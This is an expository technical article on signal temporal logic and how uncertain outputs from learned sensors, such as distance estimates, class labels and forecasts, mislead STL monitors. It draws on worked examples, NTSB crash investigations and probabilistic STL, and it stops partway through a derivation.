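# Signal temporal logic and the uncertain outputs of learned sensors

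## How signal temporal logic works and why it needs one definite signal

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a voltage, a temperature or the distance between a car and a pedestrian. One such requirement is "Stay at least 10 m away for the next two seconds." Once an engineer has written it as a formula, a computer can check whether a record of the distance meets the requirement, and by how much. Maler and Nickovic introduced STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004). Its use has since spread, and *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) mentions robotics, controller design and reinforcement learning.

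Many newer systems do not directly measure the quantity in the requirement. A driverless car may detect the pedestrian only through a camera and a neural network, which uses the images to estimate where the pedestrian is and forecast where the pedestrian will be. Together, the camera and network form a learned sensor, which is a physical sensor combined with a machine-learned model that turns its data into estimates, labels or forecasts. Estimates can be wrong, and a forecast may include several possible futures, but the rules of STL apply to a signal that has one definite value at each time.

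### Signals, predicates and operators

A signal is a function that gives one definite value, or vector of values, at each time. Time can be continuous or sampled. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) uses the sampled form, a finite list of states x₀, x₁, …, x_T. For example, a car's computer records the distance d to a pedestrian 20 times, 0.1 s apart, from 0 to 1.9 s. The distance must be at least 10 m at all 20 samples.

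The smallest statement in a formula is a predicate. It is true at time t when a function μ of the signal's value at t is at least zero. For the car, μ is d − 10. Some definitions, such as the one in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), require μ to be strictly above zero. The two conventions differ only when the pedestrian is exactly 10 m away.

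Predicates combine through the Boolean operators "not", "and" and "or", and through three timed operators. "Always" over an interval means that a statement holds at every time in it, and "eventually" means that it holds at some time in it. "Until" means that one statement holds up to some time in the interval at which a second statement holds. Intervals are relative to the time of evaluation, so the car's requirement, evaluated at time 0, is "always over [0, 1.9], d ≥ 10". Papers write "always" as G or □, "eventually" as F or ◇, and "until" as U.

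Much of the language's usefulness comes from nesting operators. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give the example of a signal x whose absolute value must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger rises, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The formula for this has an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always".

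The truth of a formula is defined recursively from the truth of its parts, down to the predicates. A second set of rules with the same structure yields a number called robustness, written ρ below. Its sign indicates whether the signal satisfies the formula, and its size is the margin. The table follows the definitions in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026). In the table, φ and ψ stand for any two formulas.

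| Formula | True at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| predicate | μ(x(t)) ≥ 0 | μ(x(t)) |
| not φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always over [a, b], φ | φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b | minimum of ρ(φ, ·) over those times |
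| eventually over [a, b], φ | φ is true at some time from t + a to t + b | maximum of ρ(φ, ·) over those times |
| φ until ψ, over [a, b] | ψ is true at some time s from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t up to s | maximum over s of the smaller of ρ(ψ, s) and the minimum of ρ(φ, ·) from t to s |

"Always" is in effect an "and" over time, so both use the minimum, and "eventually" is in effect an "or" over time, so both use the maximum. Definitions of "until" differ slightly in whether φ must hold at t and whether it must still hold at s.

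A formula also determines how much of the signal is needed to evaluate it. Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, calls this the temporal horizon. A predicate has horizon zero and the car's requirement has horizon 1.9 s. Nested intervals add up, so "eventually within T, always for S" has horizon T + S.

### A worked example

Suppose the first five of the car's 20 samples are as follows. The last column is for another requirement, that the gap reach 10.7 m at some point.

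| Time (s) | d (m) | d − 10 | d − 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 10.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | 10.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Over these five samples, "always d ≥ 10" is true with robustness 0.4, the minimum of the third column. "Eventually d ≥ 10.7" is true only because of the last sample, and its robustness is 0.1, the maximum of the fourth column. The two statements joined by "and" have robustness 0.1. "d ≥ 10 until d ≥ 10.7" also has robustness 0.1, because the second statement holds only at the last sample, with a margin of 0.1, and the smallest margin of the first statement up to that point is larger, at 0.4. If the third distance had been 9.7 m, "always d ≥ 10" would be false with robustness −0.3, however large the other four distances were. The full requirement takes the minimum over all 20 samples, so its robustness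 stays at 0.4 if the remaining 15 distances are all above 10.4 m.

Any other list of distances that differs from the recorded one by less than this number, 0.4 m, at every sample also satisfies the requirement. This geometrical meaning goes back to *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, by Fainekos and Pappas, where the robustness degree is, more generally, the distance from a signal to the nearest signal that violates the formula. That distance is hard to compute, and *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), uses recursive rules like those in the table to get a number that never exceeds it. For this to work, the value given to each predicate must itself be a distance to the boundary between true and false, as d − 10 is. An engineer who wrote the same predicate as 2(d − 10) ≥ 0 would get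 the same verdicts but a robustness of 0.8, and a deviation of 0.8 m could break the requirement.

Computing robustness from samples loses some information about the signal. A pedestrian who comes within 10.4 m for a single sample produces the same robustness as one who stays there for the whole run. A dip below 10 m between two samples goes undetected, a problem that Ničković (2008), in *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties*, illustrates with a crossing that disappears when the sampling points shift. A robustness of exactly zero does not show whether the formula is true. In Renganathan's example, the predicate is x ≥ 5 and the signal has the value 5, so the predicate is true and its negation is false, but both have robustness zero.

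### Where the logic came from

Signal temporal logic was first applied to circuits. Designers of chips that mix digital and analog parts relied on simulation and often judged the results by eye or with ad hoc scripts. A full mathematical proof that such a chip behaves correctly was mostly infeasible. Even a single simulation of a few nanoseconds of circuit behaviour often took hours or days, according to Maler and Ničković. They therefore proposed a more modest approach called monitoring, which treats the system as a black box that produces a finite number of behaviours and uses a program to check each one separately against a formula. Ničković applied the method to a FLASH memory cell and a DDR2 memory interface.

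Older temporal logics already had timed operators, but their smallest statements were propositions that were either true or false. STL added predicates on real numbers, such as "the voltage is above 1 volt". This predicate turns a voltage curve into a signal that is true or false at each moment, and the timed operators can apply to that signal.

The need for a definite signal caused no difficulty in this setting, because a circuit simulator computes and stores a voltage for each time step, and the monitor starts from the stored file. Maler's *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* describes monitoring as "agnostic about the origin of those traces", so they could equally be recordings of a real system. Current tools follow the same pattern. For example, *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a software library that computes robustness for robots and other physical systems under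 computer control.

Only the first row of the table of rules uses the signal's single value at time t, comparing μ(x(t)) with zero to decide whether a predicate is true. Every other row uses only truth values or robustness numbers from earlier steps. Suppose a learned sensor gives the distance at 0.2 s as 10.4 m with probability 0.7 and 9.6 m with probability 0.3. The comparison "d ≥ 10" then has a probability of 0.7 instead of a truth value, and the table has no rule for "and", "always" or "until" that takes probabilities as input. Without a truth value at this sample, the requirement over all 20 samples has no verdict either.

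### What "deterministic" means

Papers often express this by saying that STL applies to deterministic signals. "Deterministic" here describes the signal, not the system that produces it, so STL can still be useful when the system is random. A few terms from probability theory help to show why.

Probability theory starts from a set of possible outcomes and assigns probabilities to collections of them. A random variable assigns a number to each outcome, and its distribution describes how probable its values are. A stochastic process assigns a whole signal to each outcome. Lindemann and colleagues write it as a function X(t, ω) of time t and outcome ω. Its value at a fixed time is a random variable, such as the distance at 0.2 s, while fixing the outcome gives an ordinary function of time, called a realization of the process. A stochastic process is thus a collection of possible signals with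 a probability law over them, and each signal has a definite value at every time, as a recorded voltage does.

Lindemann and colleagues give the example of a capacitor that starts at 5 volts and discharges through a resistor of unknown resistance R. With the capacitance set to 1, the voltage after t seconds is 5·exp(−t/R). The requirement is that the voltage be at most 1 volt from 2 s onward. R is random, between 0.5 and 1.5, so the voltage is a stochastic process. But each value of R gives a fixed curve, which STL can evaluate. Because the voltage only falls, the margin is smallest at 2 s, and the robustness is 1 − 5·exp(−2/R). This is about 0.71 for R = 0.7, 0.32 for R = 1, and −0.20 for R = 1.4, where the negative value means the requirement is violated. The researchers computed the robustness of 100,000 such realizations and plotted the distribution.

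Here, a signal is deterministic if it has one value at each time, even if nobody could have predicted that value and even if chance or a neural network helped produce it. For example, Lindemann and colleagues used STL to compare four neural-network controllers that kept a simulated car in its lane.

The standard rules of STL can evaluate each realization of a random process, because each one is a definite signal. Krasowski and colleagues write that the "inherently deterministic semantics" of STL prevent it from accommodating uncertainty, but they also computed robustness directly for 1,500 simulated drone flights with random starting conditions and random disturbances, as a comparison for their own method. The rules don't give a verdict on the process as a whole. For sampled signals, the share of realizations that satisfy the formula is a well-defined probability, but finding it requires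 more than the rules in the table.

### An open future and a hidden present

If every realization is a definite signal, a system running in the real world also produces one. But the monitor may not have that signal, and this can happen in two quite different ways.

The full signal may not exist yet. At time 0 the car has one of its 20 samples, and the other 19 depend on what the pedestrian and the car do next, so many signals are still possible. In *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues draw the same contrast in verification, where most earlier work checked whether one particular trace satisfies a formula, whereas a model of a continuous system has uncountably many traces. Even a perfect distance meter could not supply the missing samples. They arrive as time passes, and sometimes the formula is decided before the last one. A single sample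 below 10 m immediately refutes "always d ≥ 10", although only the last sample can confirm it. Conversely, a single sample of at least 10 m immediately confirms "eventually d ≥ 10", which only the last sample can refute.

A signal can also exist without being observed. The pedestrian is at a definite distance from the car, but the car has only pixels and the network's estimates from them. The true physical quantities that a system does not observe directly are called its latent state. Waiting does not help in this case, because two seconds later the car has 20 estimates but still not the true distance. According to *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), almost all monitoring algorithms up to then had assumed that the sensor readings and the actual state are identical. That assumption may be harmless for a voltage probe on a test bench, but it is much harder to defend for a camera.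 Tumova and colleagues list noisy perception first among the sources of uncertainty that hinder the use of formal methods on real robots.

A mathematician could describe both situations as ignorance about which outcome ω is the actual one, with a distribution over the candidates. They are still worth distinguishing because we check them differently. We can check a two-second forecast by waiting two seconds and comparing it with what happened. Checking a distance estimate requires a second, better instrument, which is usually unavailable in ordinary traffic. If the only record of what happened comes from the same camera, then even the test of the forecast relies on estimates.

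Either gap can occur without the other. A car with an exact distance meter, halfway through its two seconds, lacks only the future distances. An old recording from a car whose only instrument was a camera has no future left to wait for, but the true distances are still unknown. A moving car with only a camera has both gaps. A finished run has neither if someone logged the true positions, on an instrumented test track or in a simulator. Plain STL applies to such a log exactly as it did to circuits in 2004, even if the car drove using a learned sensor.

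### The limitation as Sadigh and Kapoor put it

Sadigh and Kapoor ended their introduction to STL in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2016) by noting that the framework is "only defined for deterministic signals". They added that it was unclear how to include machine-learning components that use sensors to make predictions about a changing environment.

This mattered to them because they were designing controllers that plan ahead. At each step, such a controller computes the sequence of actions over a short horizon that minimizes an objective function while making the STL formula true. It never has a finished log to check. It has to evaluate the formula on a future that includes other cars or gusts of wind, and its information about them comes from sensors and predictors.

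Their first remark is correct as a point about definitions, and the capacitor example shows how widely it applies. The second raises a separate and in some ways harder problem. Even someone who knows how to treat a stochastic process must still decide where the output of a learned component enters the formula. That output might be a label with a score, a distance with an error bar, or a handful of possible paths. Sadigh and Kapoor considered a robot that finds obstacles with a camera and a classifier, and observed that the safety requirement then becomes a function of the sensor data and the classifier. Because the robot's planned path can be definite while the region it must avoid is uncertain, they put the randomness into the predicates, in a probabilistic version of the logic. For the car and the pedestrian, one could also put it into the signal by counting the pedestrian's position as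 part of the state, but d − 10 is not a single number under either description.

A simpler approach is to compute a single value at each step from whatever information the system has and treat the resulting sequence as the signal. Every rule in the table then applies again, with no need for a new logic. *STeP* (2026), a system in which vision-language models help generate a robot's actions, evaluates its formulas this way, using a single signal calculated from the state and the observation at each step.

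## What goes wrong when an estimate is treated as the signal

If the car's computer uses the network's distance estimates as d, the rules of STL give a result that is correct for the estimates but may be wrong for the true distance to the pedestrian. Suppose the first five estimates are the distances in the worked example, with 10.4 m as the third, but the pedestrian was actually 9.9 m away at that sample. The computer finds "always d ≥ 10" true with a margin of 0.4 m, although the car came too close.

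### When a bound on the error is enough

If every predicate's computed value is within ε of its true value at every sample, then the formula's computed robustness is within ε of its true robustness, however deeply its operators are nested.

The proof goes through the table of rules row by row. "Always" takes the minimum of the 20 values. If none of them falls by more than ε, the minimum can't fall by more than ε either. If none rises by more than ε, the minimum can't rise by more than ε, because the value that used to be smallest has risen by at most that much. The same argument works for the maximum. "Not" flips the sign of a number without changing the size of its error, and "until" only combines minimums and maximums. Errors therefore do not build up from one row to the next. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) prove this for formulas about the past that contain no "not" in *Vision-Based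 Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*. They describe robustness as a monotone, 1-Lipschitz function of the predicate values, meaning that raising a predicate value never lowers the robustness, and the robustness never changes by more than the largest change in any predicate value.

If the car's estimates are never wrong by more than 0.3 m, a computed robustness of 0.4 m means the true robustness is between 0.1 and 0.7 m, so the car kept the required distance. If they can be wrong by 0.5 m, the true robustness is between −0.1 and 0.9 m, and the requirement may or may not hold. Some monitors return an undecided verdict in this case.

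The bound has to apply to the predicate's value, which is not always the quantity the network estimates. For d − 10, the error in the value equals the error in d. But if the requirement is on time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed, a distance error of 1 m becomes an error of 0.1 s at 10 m/s and 1 s at 1 m/s. The bound also has to hold at all 20 samples at once, because a single larger error at the wrong moment can reverse the verdict.

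Learned sensors seldom come with such a bound. Engineers test a network on examples and report its average or typical error, which puts no limit on the largest one. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports a median error of 1.3 s in the timing of advisories from a system that detects road work zones from video. The mean error was 2.7 s, because a few errors were very large. An engineer who looked only at the median might think the system adequate for a two-second deadline. Lindemann and colleagues trace part of the problem to the long tails of training data, which include conditions such as unusual weather or lighting that the network has rarely seen. A test set drawn from the same data will also have few examples of these conditions, so the largest error in the test is a poor guide to the largest error on the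 road.

### The minimum and maximum pick out the largest errors

Even without a firm bound, random errors would cancel out in an average over 20 samples. But "always" and "eventually" use the minimum and the maximum, each of which depends on one extreme value.

Suppose the pedestrian stands 12 m away for the whole run, and each of the 20 estimates has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. An estimate falls below 10 m only if its error is below −2 m, which happens about 2.3% of the time. All 20 estimates stay above 10 m with probability 0.977²⁰, or about 63%. A monitor that checks "always at least 10 m" against these estimates therefore raises a false alarm in about 37% of runs, although the pedestrian is always 2 m beyond the limit. The lowest of the 20 errors averages about −1.9 m, so the computed robustness averages about 0.1 m, while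 the true robustness is 2 m.

Now suppose the pedestrian stays at 9 m and the requirement is "eventually at least 10 m". The requirement is false, but the monitor passes it if any of the 20 estimates reaches 10 m. Each estimate has a probability of about 16% of doing so, since this takes an error of at least 1 m. The probability that none does is 0.841²⁰, or about 3%, so the monitor wrongly passes the requirement about 97% of the time.

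More data makes this worse. With 200 estimates in the same two seconds and errors still independent, the false-alarm rate in the 12 m case would be 99%. But errors so close in time are unlikely to be independent. A camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle shifts every estimate in the same direction, and glare can last for the whole run. The next table repeats the calculation for errors that are partly or wholly shared. Each error still has a standard deviation of 1 m. In the middle column, half of its variance comes from an offset shared by all 20 samples, and in the last column all of it does.

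| True distance and wrong verdict | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m, "always at least 10 m" fails | 37% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 9 m, "eventually at least 10 m" passes | 97% | 65% | 16% |
| 9 m, "always at least 10 m" passes | about 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.15% | 16% |

Correlation makes the first two mistakes rarer and the third far more common. The third is the dangerous one, because the pedestrian is too close for the whole run and the monitor raises no alarm. This takes 20 large errors in a row, all in the same direction, if the errors are independent, but only one if the error is fully shared. An engineer who assumed independence would expect many false alarms and practically no missed violations, and so would badly underestimate the missed violations when errors are correlated.

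Some STL monitors treat constant error and fluctuating error separately. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) describes one that allows for an unknown constant offset plus fluctuating noise, following the distinction between "trueness" and "precision" in the ISO 5725 measurement standard. The paper applies the same idea to time stamps, which may all be late by the same unknown delay and also jitter from one observation to the next.

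Smoothing the estimates reduces only the independent part of the error. Averaging five successive estimates reduces a standard deviation of 1 m to 0.45 m and nearly eliminates the false alarms at 12 m, but it does not change an offset shared by all five. Averaging can also hide a real violation. If the true distance is 12 m at four samples and 9 m at the fifth, the average is 11.4 m.

### When the predicate has nothing to refer to

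At some samples there may be no estimate, or an estimate of the wrong thing. The discussion so far has assumed that neither happens. In a typical system, a detector marks objects in each image and assigns each a class, such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". A second program, the tracker, decides which detections in successive images belong to the same object. The variable d is defined only if both programs succeed.

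*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists the ways learned sensors fail. The detector may miss an object, mark one that is not there, or mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist. The sensors may be unable to cover a whole region, or the output may arrive late. Only drift, where the system places a real object slightly off its true position, resembles the errors in metres discussed in the last two sections.

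The programmer must decide in advance what the computer enters for d when the detector misses the pedestrian at a sample, and each choice builds in an assumption. Entering a very large distance treats the road as empty, so a missed pedestrian makes "always d ≥ 10" easier to satisfy. Repeating the last value assumes that nobody moved. Entering zero causes an alarm at every missed detection. A swapped identity is harder to notice because no entry is missing. If the tracker confuses two pedestrians, the list may contain three distances to one of them followed by 17 to the other. An STL formula can still be evaluated on this list, although the list doesn't record the distance to either pedestrian throughout.

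A missed detection matters more when the detector also misses the images around it. In a scenario with a stopped car ahead, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a tracker that loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and by the paper's calculation five more misses lead to a crash. The tracker could bridge the same 14 misses if they were scattered over a minute. If the detector missed 10% of images independently, the probability of nine consecutive misses at any given point would be one in a billion, but a shared cause such as glare can easily produce them.

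A tracker may lose an object's location history if the detector misses the object for too long. In the driving software that *ADPerf* (2025) tested, the tracker treated an obstacle as gone if the detector had missed it for more than one second. When the obstacle reappeared, the software had no previous locations for it and predicted its path poorly. The mismatch between predicted paths and detected locations made the car replan so often that it froze.

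Most detection errors are harmless. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) rated phantom objects by how much speed a car would lose braking for them, and missed objects by the hardest braking they would require. On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose. A detector's overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how often a safety verdict will be wrong.

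### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

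The software predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history, the list of places where the system had already detected it. The class supplied a typical goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was expected to continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the history. Objects of the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. The table condenses the NTSB's timeline.

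| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
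| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software had a series of positions moving steadily across the road, which would have shown that she was crossing, but it set them aside each time it changed her class. Even at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, when the class had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their observed speed if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

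At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. An STL monitor using the software's own predictions would have evaluated the requirement "the planned path always avoids the object's predicted path" as true until 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then suppressed braking for one second, by design, to guard against false alarms, and the SUV hit her at 39 mph.

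The perception failure was one of several failures that led to the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier locations when its classification changed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also replayed the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly about 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That version included many other changes, so the replay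 does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping earlier locations.

### A changing lead vehicle in Philadelphia

A more recent investigation also found that a variable had changed what it referred to, this time without any change of class. On March 3, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 72 mph in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on a motorway in Philadelphia, and two people died. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes the Ford's record of the distance to the "lead vehicle", taken five times a second over the last two seconds before the crash.

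At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the record shows a vehicle 71 m ahead, with a time to collision of just over 7 seconds. Investigators concluded that this was probably another car, a Hyundai Genesis, which had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. The Elantra was nearer, at about 64 m, and the Ford would reach it in 2 seconds. The next six entries are "No vehicle". At 0.4 seconds, the record shows a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, which was the Elantra.

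A monitor that read this column as one signal would have been wrong for most of the two seconds. "Time to collision at least 3 seconds" would have been true at first, with a margin of more than 4 seconds, because of a car that the Ford was not going to hit. If the monitor then took "No vehicle" to mean an empty road, the requirement would have stayed true until 0.4 seconds before impact. The Ford tracked several objects but recorded only the lead vehicle, so the column does not show everything the system had detected. But the automatic emergency braking did not engage either, and the NTSB thought this was probably because only the radar had detected the Elantra. It did not find this surprising, since the speed was well above those in the usual tests. The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond, due to alcohol and distraction, as the probable cause, and it attributed the distraction to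 overreliance on and misuse of the hands-free system.

An entry such as "No vehicle" can mean that the road is empty or that the sensor is not working well enough to detect a vehicle, and the computer may be unable to distinguish the two. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system when glare, dust or other airborne matter reduces visibility. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings are from an early stage of the investigation, which the agency upgraded in March 2026.

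### A single forecast hides the other futures

Even with perfect detection and tracking, the future would remain uncertain. Many prediction networks are deterministic and give only one sequence of future values for each past. In *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ma, Stankovic and colleagues (2020) compared ten-hour stretches of air-quality records from 437 stations in China. The stretches had the same average levels in each of the first five hours, but the next five hours differed widely. In a second dataset, of traffic in New York, the spread was smaller when the matching past was longer. If pedestrians are similar in this respect, discarding an object's history, as Uber's software did, makes its future harder to predict.

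Ma and colleagues also counted how many stretches satisfied "always below a threshold". Raising the threshold from 50 to 51, which has the same effect as an error of one unit in every value, increased the count from 2,807 to 2,895, or about 3%. They considered this too large to ignore. The added stretches were all close to the threshold, where a forecast most needs to be right.

A single forecast can be misleading even when it is a sensible summary of the possibilities. Suppose the pedestrian will stay at least 12 m away with probability 0.8 and come within 6 m with probability 0.2. The most likely future satisfies "always d ≥ 10" with a robustness of 2, but that number does not reflect the 0.2 probability of a violation.

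Averaging the futures can be worse. Suppose two equally likely futures both start at 12 m. In one, the distance falls to 9 m at 0.5 s and returns to 12 m by 1.0 s. In the other, it stays at 12 m until 1.0 s and falls to 9 m at 1.5 s. Their average never drops below 10.5 m, so it satisfies the requirement with a robustness of 0.5, even though the car violates the requirement by 1 m in both futures.

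For any requirement like the car's, the minimum of the average distances is never lower than the average of the minimums, so an average forecast makes the "always" requirement look at least as safely met as it is on average. Random errors in estimates make it look less safely met. A monitor that combines noisy estimates of the past with an average forecast of the future has both biases, and there is no reason for them to cancel.

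### Estimates, labels and forecasts

These failures come from three kinds of output, and a repair for one of them may do nothing for another.

An estimate is a number for a present quantity, such as a distance of 10.4 m. Its error is also in metres, so an engineer can try to bound it or describe its distribution, then work out the effect on robustness. That description has to include how errors at different times are related, or the third row of the table of wrong verdicts will be far too low.

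The difference between the labels "pedestrian" and "bicycle" cannot be measured in metres. Many classifiers attach a score to each label, but using that score as a predicate can hide a violation. For example, the requirement "if the object is a pedestrian, then d ≥ 10" might count an object as a pedestrian when its score is at least 0.5. In STL this means "not a pedestrian, or d ≥ 10", so its robustness is the larger of 0.5 minus the score and d − 10. For a pedestrian with a score of 0.4 at a distance of 6 m, that is the larger of 0.1 and −4. The formula is true with a margin of 0.1, and it would still be true if the pedestrian were touching the car. The robustness calculation also compares a difference between scores with a distance in metres, although these are different quantities. A better bound on the distance does not fix either problem. The system has to check the requirement under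 every label that is still plausible, and keep the object's history when the label changes.

Better cameras can improve the starting point of a forecast, but a pedestrian who has not decided whether to cross could still do either, so the monitor needs several possible paths or a distribution over them. Those paths may also depend on what the car does next, since a pedestrian may wait for a car that speeds up and walk in front of one that slows down.

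## Attaching a probability to each predicate

Given a distribution over possible distances instead of a single distance, we can calculate the probability that the distance is at least 10 m. Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic (PrSTL), which Sadigh and Kapoor introduced, compares that probability with a required level such as 95%. The result is either true or false, so "and", "always" and "until" work as they do in STL.

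### Why the requirement should depend on what the system believes

Suppose a car must stay at least 10 m from pedestrians, and its camera estimates that one is 12 m away, once in clear daylight and once in glare. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 m in daylight and 2 m in glare, but plain STL, applied to the estimate, gives a robustness of 2 m both times. An engineer could add a fixed safety margin to the required 10 m. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% confidence requires a margin of 3.3 m in glare but only 0.8 m in daylight, so a fixed margin large enough for glare is larger than necessary in daylight. If the requirement instead sets a minimum probability that the pedestrian is at least 10 m away, the margin grows and shrinks with the uncertainty.

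Tiger and Heintz (2020) tested this in *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* on a simulated drone that must stay above 3 m. The drone rises and sinks for 300 seconds, while the standard deviation of the noise in its altitude readings varies between 1 cm and 40 cm. A Kalman filter, which combines the noisy readings with a model of the drone's motion, estimates the altitude as a mean and a variance. The table gives false alarms as a share of the samples when the drone was above 3 m, and missed violations as a share of the remaining samples.

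| Rule | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| reading above 3 m | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| estimated mean above 3 m | 6.5% | 13.3% |
| estimated mean above 3.784 m | 65.6% | 0% |
| probability of being above 3 m exceeds 95% | 18.7% | 0.15% |

The probabilistic rule missed almost as few violations as the fixed margin and raised far fewer false alarms, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed margin. Tiger and Heintz took the 0.784 m from a two-sided 95% interval, which makes it a 97.5% test against flying too low. Their formula for the drone's path also never takes it above 3.7 m, so even a perfect estimate would fail the fixed-margin rule. A smaller margin would have done better, but any fixed margin is too large when the readings are good or too small when they are bad. The probabilistic rule avoids this problem as long as the filter has the correct noise level for each reading,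 as it did here.

Putting the belief into the requirement also helps when a robot discovers obstacles as it moves, because the robot cannot start with a fixed formula that specifies where they are. Sadigh and Kapoor let the distribution inside each predicate change whenever new sensor data arrive, so the formula can change from one time step to the next.

### The predicate and its tolerance

Each PrSTL predicate contains a random parameter α, such as the pedestrian's position or the weights of a classifier. Its function λ depends on both α and the value x(t) of a definite signal, such as the car's own planned position, and the predicate is true at time t when

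P(λ(α, x(t)) < 0) > 1 − ε.

Here negative values satisfy the predicate, the reverse of the convention for μ, so the car's λ is 10 − d. The tolerance ε is the probability of failure that the engineer accepts, which is 0.05 for a 95% requirement. Each predicate can have its own tolerance and its own random parameter, and both can change over time.

The operators keep their usual truth rules. "Always over [0, 1.9], d ≥ 10 with probability above 95%" is true when all 20 probabilities exceed 95%. This is not the same as a 95% probability of keeping the distance throughout.

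If α has only one possible value, every probability is 0 or 1. The predicate is then true exactly when λ is below zero, and PrSTL becomes ordinary STL. An engineer can therefore mix certain and uncertain requirements in one formula. Sadigh and Kapoor, for example, combine deterministic limits on a drone's control inputs with probabilistic statements about obstacles.

### From a probability to a constraint on the plan

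In general, computing the probability means integrating over all values of α, which can be too slow for a controller that compares many possible plans. Sadigh and Kapoor therefore focus on predicates in which α has a normal (Gaussian) distribution and λ is αᵀx, a weighted sum of the state variables with α as the weights.

The car example fits this form if the pedestrian is straight ahead. Let s be the car's position along the road and q the pedestrian's uncertain position, so that d = q − s. Then λ = 10 − q + s, which equals αᵀx for the state x = (s, 1) and weights α = (1, 10 − q). Adding a constant 1 to the state is a common way to include a term that does not multiply any state variable.

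If α has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the probability becomes a constraint on x in four steps:

1. The sum αᵀx is also normally distributed, with mean μᵀx and variance xᵀΣx. Its standard deviation is √(xᵀΣx).
2. The probability that αᵀx is below zero is therefore Φ(−μᵀx / √(xᵀΣx)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.
3. This probability exceeds 1 − ε exactly when −μᵀx / √(xᵀΣx) > Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).
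4. Multiplying by the standard deviation and rearranging gives μᵀx + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)·√(xᵀΣx) < 0.

The middle lines of Sadigh and Kapoor's derivation divide by the variance instead of its square root, but their final constraint uses the square root and agrees with step 4.

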